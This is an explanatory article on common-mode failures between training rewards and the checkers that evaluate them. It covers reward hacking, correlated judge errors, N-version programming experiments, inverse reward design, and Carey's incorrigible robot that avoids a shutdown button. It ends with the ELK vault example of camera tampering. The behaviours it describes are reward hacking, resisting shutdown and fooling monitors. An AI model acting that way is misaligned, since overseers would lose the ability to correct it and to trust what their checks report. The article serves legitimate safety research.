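# Common-mode failures between a reward and the tools that check it

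## What a common-mode failure is and how shared error is measured

A common-mode failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail on the same case because of something they share. The term comes from safety engineering, where designers add backup parts so that a single fault does not cause an accident. Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies the term to components that fail in the same manner from one event or cause. A companion entry, *common cause failures* (2015), notes that redundancy is less effective when a single cause can produce several failures. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system with one tool and check it with others, because a checking tool is of little use if it goes wrong wherever the training tool does.

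The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. Training pushes the policy to raise a score called the reward, which stands in for what the designer wants and can be wrong. A checker is any tool for finding out whether the reward led to the behaviour people wanted, such as a test, a human review or a judge model that grades or compares outputs (a language-model judge). Reward hacking happens when a policy raises the reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, attributes reward hacking to omissions and artifacts that the policy can exploit.

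Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean room, and the robot's reward rises as a ceiling camera detects less dust. During training, the policy learns that pushing dust under the rug earns as much reward as sucking it up. The owner then checks the floor by photographing it with a phone. The phone has a better lens than the ceiling camera, but its picture also shows a spotless floor because neither camera can see under the rug. The owner would find the dust by lifting the rug.

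The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a reward as a lossy compression of everything the designer cares about, so quite different behaviours get the same score. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument may score equally. A checker also compresses, and it can miss the reward's errors when it discards the same information.

### Weak checkers and checks that nobody ran

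Bad behaviour can also go undetected because a checker is weak, rather than because it shares the reward's errors. Suppose the owner glances at the floor in poor light and overlooks a third of the crumbs. The owner misses crumbs the camera saw as often as crumbs the camera missed. A brighter lamp or a second look will help with the crumbs, but not with the dust under the rug.

Or suppose the owner had planned to lift the rug every month but never did. The check would have worked, so the remedy is to carry it out. An investigator who calls this a common-mode failure will look for a better check, even though the household already had a good one.

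Telling these apart requires ground truth, meaning the correct label, obtained without using the checker. An investigator can then test whether the checker ran on the bad cases at all, and whether it missed those the reward also got wrong more often than other bad cases. A higher miss rate on those cases points to shared error, though the cause may be hard to find, since even separately built designs tend to fail together on inputs that are hard for all of them.

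### Why redundancy depends on independence

Engineers often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025) give a numerical example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. One safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a one in ten billion chance if their failures are independent. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, which is higher than with the single better safeguard.

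*Item C-13*, a generic concern listed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at first covered failures of identical components in near-identical conditions. The commission later widened it to include other multiple failures, such as those that arise when a plant uses the same sensors for control and protection. Sharing sensors in this way is closely analogous to having a reward and a checker read the same signal. When a reading is faulty, the control system acts on it, and the protection system uses the same reading to determine whether anything is wrong.

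The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, distinguishes a fault in a computer-based system from the event that triggers it. A systematic fault can exist in several systems at once and do no harm until a specific event triggers it. In AI training, the policy produces millions of events that could trigger such a fault.

### Two checkers

Most real pairs of checkers lie somewhere between full independence and full overlap. Error correlation measures a pair's position in this range by how much more often the two checkers err on the same items than their separate error rates would predict.

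Consider only bad cases, the ones a checker ought to catch. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first checker misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define E₂ likewise for the second. Each checker misses a share p. The chance that both miss is the average of the product E₁E₂, and by the definition of covariance that average equals p² plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is the correlation φ (phi) times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). So

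P(both miss) = p² + φ·p(1 − p).

If each checker misses 10% of bad cases (p = 0.1) and their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), 1% of bad cases get past both. With φ = 0.4, the figure is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. Of the bad cases that get past the first checker, an independent second checker would catch 90%, while the correlated one catches 54%, even though it also catches 90% of bad cases overall.

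Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checkers with different miss rates:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate at which two checkers both miss cannot exceed the miss rate of the better one. If their individual miss rates are 10% and 5%, their joint miss rate is 0.5% when their misses are independent and 5% in the worst case. Two pairs of checkers with the same individual accuracies can therefore differ tenfold in what they let through. In the worst case, the correlation between their misses (φ) is only about 0.69, because the weaker checker also misses cases that the better one catches. So even when the correlation is well below 1, the weaker checker may catch nothing that the better one misses.

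The joint miss rate depends on each checker's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a more diverse checker may not lower it much. Starting from the pair above (p = 0.1, φ = 0.4), suppose a developer replaces the second checker with one that halves the correlation to φ = 0.2 but misses 20% of bad cases. The joint miss rate becomes 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.044, compared with 0.046 for the original pair. Gorbett and colleagues make the same point, that diversity gained by reducing accuracy may leave the joint miss rate unchanged.

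### A panel of judges

Developers often average the scores of several judges, hoping that individual errors will cancel. How much they cancel depends on how correlated the errors are across judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives this from the variance of an average.

Let k judges each have an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains k variances, one per judge, and k(k − 1) covariances of size rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

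Var(average error) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²·[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

If n judges were fully independent, their average would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual panel:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Five judges with r = 0.4 give 5/2.6, or about 1.9 effective votes. Ten give 2.2 and a hundred give just under 2.5. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, here 2.5, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it past that limit. Survey statisticians have long used this correction, which goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on sampling. The value 0.4 is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, and *SynthAVE* (2026) found 0.36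 among 21 judge configurations, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes.

The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it does not give the chance that every judge is wrong on the same item. For two judges, the correlation and the miss rates determine that chance. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that they do not determine it for three or more models.

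Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often all the checkers fail together. Suppose bad cases come in four equally common kinds, and three checkers each miss two of the kinds, or half of all bad cases. In one arrangement, all three miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other kinds. In another, all three catch the first kind, and a different pair of checkers misses each of the other kinds. Every pair of checkers has zero correlation in both arrangements, but all three fail together on a quarter of bad cases in the first and on none in the second.

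A developer also can't identify shared error from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a private part. Averaging reduces the private part but not the common part, and disagreement between judges reflects only the private part. Judges who agree closely may therefore be accurate, or they may all be wrong in the same direction. If every judge overrates confident answers by ten points, the scores look the same as if confident answers really were ten points better. A developer needs evidence from outside the panel to distinguish these cases.

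### Why training makes shared error worse

These formulas all describe a fixed set of cases, but training changes the set. It makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, including those that the reward overrates. A checker with unrelated errors still catches the overrated outputs at its usual rate, but they are the ones that a checker with the same fault as the reward is most likely to miss.

Suppose the shared fault affects one bad output in a thousand. An audit of a thousand bad outputs will find about one example, too few to cause concern. If training then makes that kind of output the norm, the checker will pass nearly everything, even though it has not changed and the audit was done properly.

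Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this growth in a controlled setting. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers, using a correct automatic grader to which they added one fault at a time. Random faults, which flip the grade regardless of what the answer looks like, mostly slowed training. Systematic false positives, where the grader accepts wrong answers that have a particular property, did far more harm. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500, and learning stalled because almost every attempt now earned full marks. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation program code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that this model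 finished with 0.6% of answers correct, against 85.6% under a faultless grader.

The grader's starting error rate did not reliably predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the "close enough" fault so that it covered only answers on one side of the true value. The grader then accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training ended with a worse result. Exploitation of a fault does not always grow during training, however. Trigger phrases that were rare at first and tended to accompany worse answers became rarer, because the policy rarely received the extra reward and other training pressures discouraged the phrases.

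These faults were planted in an arithmetic exercise, but unplanted faults can grow too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small policy against an ordinary language-model judge. The judge accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% late in the run. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also observed that almost all published error rates for such graders come from fixed sets of outputs, the setting least likely to reveal the problem.

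Selection has a similar effect even without training. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned checker picked the best of N candidate programs. As N grew, its score for the chosen program kept rising, but the program's true quality peaked near N = 512 and then fell. When a check that ran the programs made the selection instead, quality kept improving up to N = 2,048.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives some of the arithmetic behind such results. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, about 83% are wrong. Persistent search on hard problems therefore accumulates wrong answers that the checker passed, and a second checker with the same weakness will pass them too.

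*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robot policies, recommends scoring a trained policy twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a held-out panel, whose verdicts are never used to train or select the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model, called the reference judge, as its held-out check. The paper looks for the point where the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, without treating the reference judge as ground truth. A constant bias in either judge cannot cause this divergence. If both judges share an error, however, their scores may never diverge, because the error raises both.

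### What a reward and a checker can share

The overlap can enter at several points, some of them easy to overlook when the two tools have different names and different makers.

- The signal. Both tools may read the same sensor, log or user response, as in the nuclear plant whose protection system depends on the control system's instruments. Whatever corrupts the reading corrupts both verdicts.
- The judge. A developer may use one language model to supply the reward and then use the same model to evaluate the result. Outputs that learned to please it in training will please it again.
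- The rubric, a written list of weighted criteria against which a judge grades an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge with a panel of three stronger ones that apply the same rubric. Any gap between them reveals the training judge's errors, but if the rubric omits something important, all four judges omit it.
- The training data. A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to give outputs a numerical score. Two reward models that learned from the same human ratings can both pick up the raters' habits, such as a liking for long answers.
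- The assumed list of failures. A monitor watches outputs or internal states for a named kind of misbehaviour. If the people who designed the reward and the people who designed the monitor worked from the same list, a failure missing from the list gets past both.

A second copy of the training judge is the same model, with the same training data and usually the same rubric. A judge from another company is a different model and may have been trained on partly different data, but switching to it leaves the rubric unchanged. The error correlation measures only the combined effect of these overlaps, so finding the source of the shared error means changing one shared element at a time while holding the others fixed.

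## Twenty-seven programs written separately that failed together

One obvious way to keep two tools from sharing a mistake is to have different people build them without consulting each other. Software engineers developed this idea in the late 1970s as N-version programming. Several programmers or teams write versions of a program from the same specification, every version runs on every input, and the system uses the output most of them agree on.

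By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used such pairs for signalling around Gothenburg. Some engineers also wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers. Both uses depended on the programs failing independently, which nobody had properly tested. John Knight and Nancy Leveson designed an experiment to test this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

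### A million simulated radar readings

Students in advanced computer science classes each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem from an aerospace company. The program reads a set of points representing radar echoes and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference books.

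Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

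Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two inputs eight failed together. To find out how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate pᵢ and calculated P₀, the chance that no program fails on a given input, and P₁, the chance that exactly one does:

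P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, puts this at about 127 joint failures over a million inputs. The actual number was ten times higher. Chance variation around 127 has a standard deviation of only about 11. The test statistic, which is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts, was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

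One Irvine program failed on 97 of the million inputs. A Virginia program that was right 99.8% of the time overall also failed on 94 of those 97. It would have been almost useless as a backup for the Irvine program, and nobody could have told this from its overall accuracy. All the common faults that the researchers had analysed at that point involved programs from both universities, so the overlap did not come from classmates thinking alike.

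### Two mistakes that several programmers made

Some of the conditions required the programs to compare angles, using a function that treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but cosines hardly change near zero. Angles of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by 0.001, while their cosines differ by only 0.0000005, so the function may treat the cosines as equal but the angles as different. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

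Another condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and it is 180 when the point where it is measured lies between the others. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

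Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, which working separately does not fix. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch mistakes unique to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many programmers share. If that is right, debugging each program separately makes it more reliable, but a larger share of the remaining faults will be common to several programs.

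Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. In their later analysis, the researchers found that the same input could trigger seemingly unrelated faults in different programs, sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

### Why separate authors do not make independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. Their model defines the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of all the programs people might write for the specification that would fail on x. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a flight-control system, where inputs from a landing in severe wind shear are harder to program for than those from level flight in good weather.

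Now pick two programs at random, with no influence of either author on the other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is the joint failure rate expected if the programs' failures were independent across all inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. So two programs can fail independently on each input and still fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates.

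Suppose 90% of inputs have difficulty 0.001 and the other 10% have difficulty 0.1. The mean difficulty is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, so a typical program fails on about 1.1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.0109², or about 0.000119. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010009, which is 8.4 times as high.

The extra failures arise because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. If the first program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, and the second program's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. The error correlation φ in this example is only about 0.08, but when failures are rare, even a correlation this small can multiply the number of joint failures several times.

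Adding programs to a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs it increases them. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, a single program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. When more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, each added pair of voters makes the wrong result more likely. For example, if 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails 64.8% of the time.

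### Programs built by different methods

The model assumes that every program comes from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that people build by deliberately different methods, for example with different languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B

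P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. When the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose method B has difficulty 0.1 on a different tenth of inputs from method A. The joint failure rate falls to 0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.00002. That is less than a fifth of the rate under independence and about a forty-eighth of the rate when both methods struggle with the same inputs.

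Such a result is much harder to get in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the correlation calculated from the Knight and Leveson data was positive. It was negative in data from another experiment, which they call rather contrived, and establishing this took 42 programs, far more than any real project would have. A developer who can't measure the covariance still has some reason to mix methods. If two methods produce equally reliable programs that tend to fail on different inputs, a pair with one program from each will on average fail together less often than a pair from one method. But with majority votes among three programs, mixing methods can make the result worse.

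### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped originate N-version programming, attacked the experiment for years, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this, and that their programs were more reliable than the programs in the critics' own experiments whose failure rates were known. The study that Avizienis cited as contrary evidence had counted identical faults in six programs, but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

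The programmers were students, most with less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The critics had used students too. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none. Shape of Code points out that later studies found much lower error rates, and infers that using students made the 1986 programs less reliable. That may well be so, but better programmers' programs would fail independently only if the programmers also found all inputs equally hard.

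Knight and Leveson acknowledged from the start that they had tested only one task and that their result might not extend to others. A group led by Eckhardt then ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from a separate NASA project at four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Two small tasks are weak evidence about large systems, although the variance argument doesn't depend on the task.

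The strongest remaining objection is that the programs shared a specification, which could have caused their common faults. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities, and they believed that none of the common faults came from it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. They failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. A few of these programs went wrong because of an ambiguity that Knight and Leveson had missed. The specification doesn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the choice matters at limited precision.

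Most of the shared failures had a different source. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. This is a geometry mistake, much like those the students made forty years earlier, and a clearer document might not have prevented it. Using a different programming language didn't prevent it either. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

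### What voting still gained

Voting can reduce failures even when programs don't fail independently. In the 1986 data, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times, a reduction by a factor of more than fifteen. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a vote would have failed only about once in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

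These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The designer of a particular system therefore has to measure its joint failures, which takes a lot of testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in a million, the number is about 4.6 million. Independence was attractive partly because it seemed to reduce the testing needed, since an engineer could test two programs to one in a thousand each and multiply to get one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. The same problem arises when someone multiplies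 the strength of several lines of evidence in a safety argument, or counts the votes of a panel of language models as if they were independent.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the coding agents' 48 programs and had each trio vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. The worst single program had failed on 10,469 inputs, nearly all of which no other program failed on, while no trio failed on more than 419. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs had also failed together on 419 inputs. The other two members of a trio could outvote a program with an unusual fault, but if two members shared the circle mistake, the majority gave the wrong answer.

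## Two thought experiments: a reward that omits lava and a camera that can be fooled

Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because a reference program gave them the right answers. The designer of a reward usually has no such reference, and may overlook a situation that nobody thought to test. AI safety researchers have studied this problem with thought experiments simple enough to work out by hand. In one, a robot encounters lava that its designer forgot about. In another, a camera pointed at a diamond may show a false picture.

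### A robot that meets lava for the first time

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot drives well on her training map. It is then used somewhere with lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, and it drives across the lava if that is the shortest route. More tests on the training map would not have helped, because the map and the reward both left out lava.

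The proposed remedy, inverse reward design, uses the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, but not necessarily elsewhere.

Let each route have a list of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and let a reward be a list of weights on those features. Call the reward Alice wrote s, and call a candidate for her true reward w. The robot works out the average features φ(s) of the routes it would take on the training map if it followed s. The chance that Alice would write s if w were her true reward is then

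P(s | w) = exp(β · w·φ(s)) / Z(w).

Here w·φ(s) measures how good those routes are under w, and β is how reliable the robot assumes Alice to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives P(w | s) ∝ P(s | w) · P(w), where P(w) is the robot's prior.

The training map has no lava, so every route on it crosses zero lava squares. The lava weight in w is therefore multiplied by zero, both in w·φ(s) and throughout Z(w). Two candidates that differ only in lava weight explain Alice's choice equally well, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before it saw her reward.

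Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and lava is equally likely to be worth an extra 10, 0 or −10 points per square. A four-step route with two squares of lava would score 16, −4 or −24, which averages −4. A ten-step route around the lava scores −10, so a robot that maximises the average drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −24 through the lava and −10 around it, so the robot goes around.

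They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It could also avoid lava in a harder version, with only 50 raw measurements per square and no predefined lava feature. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as target, and the robot also used the classifier's output to infer Alice's intentions.

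In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed on every square of the training map. Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The training map gave no reason to prefer either sensor, so the cautious robot went to the real target, where both agreed. If lava had looked like the target to both, no weighting of their readings could have distinguished lava from the target, and the worst-case rule would not have helped.

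Inverse reward design therefore corrects for omissions of things that never came up in training. The drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also depends on two assumptions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that the candidate rewards include the true reward, or something close to it. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the colors would express what Alice wants, and the robot would be choosing among wrong rewards. The second is that the formula describes how designers make mistakes. It treats their errors as independent, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

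Asking Alice more questions can reduce the uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight from a list, a nonstop one for $7. She also dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. From her reward, the assistant can infer only that the $7 flight was best. The new method asks her to choose between two rewards, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight, and her answer reveals the missing preference. In simulations this often recovered the true reward, but the simulated designers chose their answers using the same formula the method uses to interpret them, so the tests could not show what happens when real designers err in some other way.

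### Five rewards from one designer

A designer who writes one reward for many environments often finds that a change which helps in one does harm in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them. They assume that the rewards are independent of each other given the true reward, meaning that the designer makes a fresh attempt each time. For rewards s₁ to s_N, written for environments M₁ to M_N, the evidence then multiplies:

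P(w | s₁, …, s_N) ∝ P(s₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(s_N | w, M_N) × P(w).

This worked well in two user studies. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five small grid worlds. The other used a robot arm. Averaged over the two, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one, and the gap between the reward the robot earned in new environments and the best it could have earned was 69.8% smaller. But the researchers showed participants in the grid-world study the correct route and asked for a reward that would reproduce it, so a designer's mistaken idea of good behaviour couldn't affect the results.

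Suppose lava does appear in all five training environments, and each time the designer writes a reward that sends the robot across it. Suppose also that the designer has an 80% chance of writing such a reward if lava is harmless and a 20% chance if it is dangerous. Each reward then favours "lava is harmless" by 4 to 1, and under the independence assumption the five together favour it by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But perhaps the designer decided once that lava was harmless and wrote the same belief into all five rewards. In that case the last four add no evidence, and the total remains 4 to 1.

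A robot that starts with even odds ends up 99.9% sure that lava is not dangerous in one case (1,024 to 1) and 80% sure in the other (4 to 1). This difference can defeat cautious planning. If the robot checks its route against 100 sampled rewards, about twenty of them will treat lava as dangerous at 4 to 1. At 1,024 to 1, there is only about a 9% chance that even one will.

The robot can't tell from the five rewards which case it is in, but its model could include both. If there is a one in ten chance that the designer decided once and copied the decision, the probability of five "harmless" rewards is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ = 0.375 if lava is harmless, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0203 if it is dangerous. The ratio is about 18 to 1, so even a small chance of copying removes most of the apparent evidence. Hiring five designers would help only if they did not share the misconception, and Knight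 and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes without consulting each other.

### Robots that stop accepting correction

If a reward may be wrong, people may want to correct the robot while it runs. A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has some reason to accept correction, because an order to stop is evidence that its current plan is bad. Whether it does depends on how it uses its model to interpret the order.

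*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step. The robot estimates what the person wants from the orders so far, then does whatever is best by that estimate. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the robot does better on average by disobeying some orders. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

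They then simulated robots with the wrong list of features, meaning the things the person might care about. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and in the long run performed just as well. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose a person orders a detour around lava, and the robot has no feature for lava. Its model includes no preference that would make the longer route worthwhile, so it treats the order as a mistake and drives straight on.

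Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, and they propose a test for missing ones. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if it had received only that order. Under their estimation method, a robot should follow a single order whenever any preference in its model would justify it. If the calculated action often differs from the order, this suggests that the orders depend on something missing from the model, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen results when no features were missing.

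*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that such a test would miss. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a robot working for a person whose goals it has to infer. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. If the person keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The test misses the fault because it depends on the same list of actions as the model it is supposed to check.

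Carey also shows that a single wrong sign in the reward can remove the incentive to obey. In this game, the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on θ, a fact about the person's preferences that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the person knows but the robot does not. In 90% of cases, the robot has the correct reward for the risky action, 2 − 52θ. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus.

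| | Risky action, correct reward | Risky action, faulty reward | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

With the faulty reward, the risky action scores higher than the safe one for either value of θ, so learning θ can't change the robot's choice. θ = 1 coincides with a faulty reward 5% of the time, and the robot then loses 50 points. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

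Adding a shutdown option worth 0 changes nothing if the robot may decide whether to use it. Shutting down is never the best action under the faulty reward, so the robot can interpret an order to shut down only as one of the person's rare random errors. The robot is uncertain about θ, but its model excludes the possibility that the formula containing θ is wrong.

Carey then considers several patches. If the robot has to obey shutdown orders automatically, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can find a way around it. A large reward for shutting down makes correctly programmed robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing. Another patch gives the robot, on shutdown, exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button lowers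 the robot's reward even slightly, and fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly.

Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. It would share very little with the parts it guards against. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, a requirement the patches failed to meet, and Carey does not supply a design. Carey chose the 10% error rate and the 50-point loss for illustration, so these games show that deference can fail but not how often it would.

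### The diamond in the vault

A person can order a shutdown only after noticing that something is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers an AI system whose plans might prevent anyone from noticing. The system runs a vault that protects a diamond. A part called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from that model.

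Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks equally good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The developers add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

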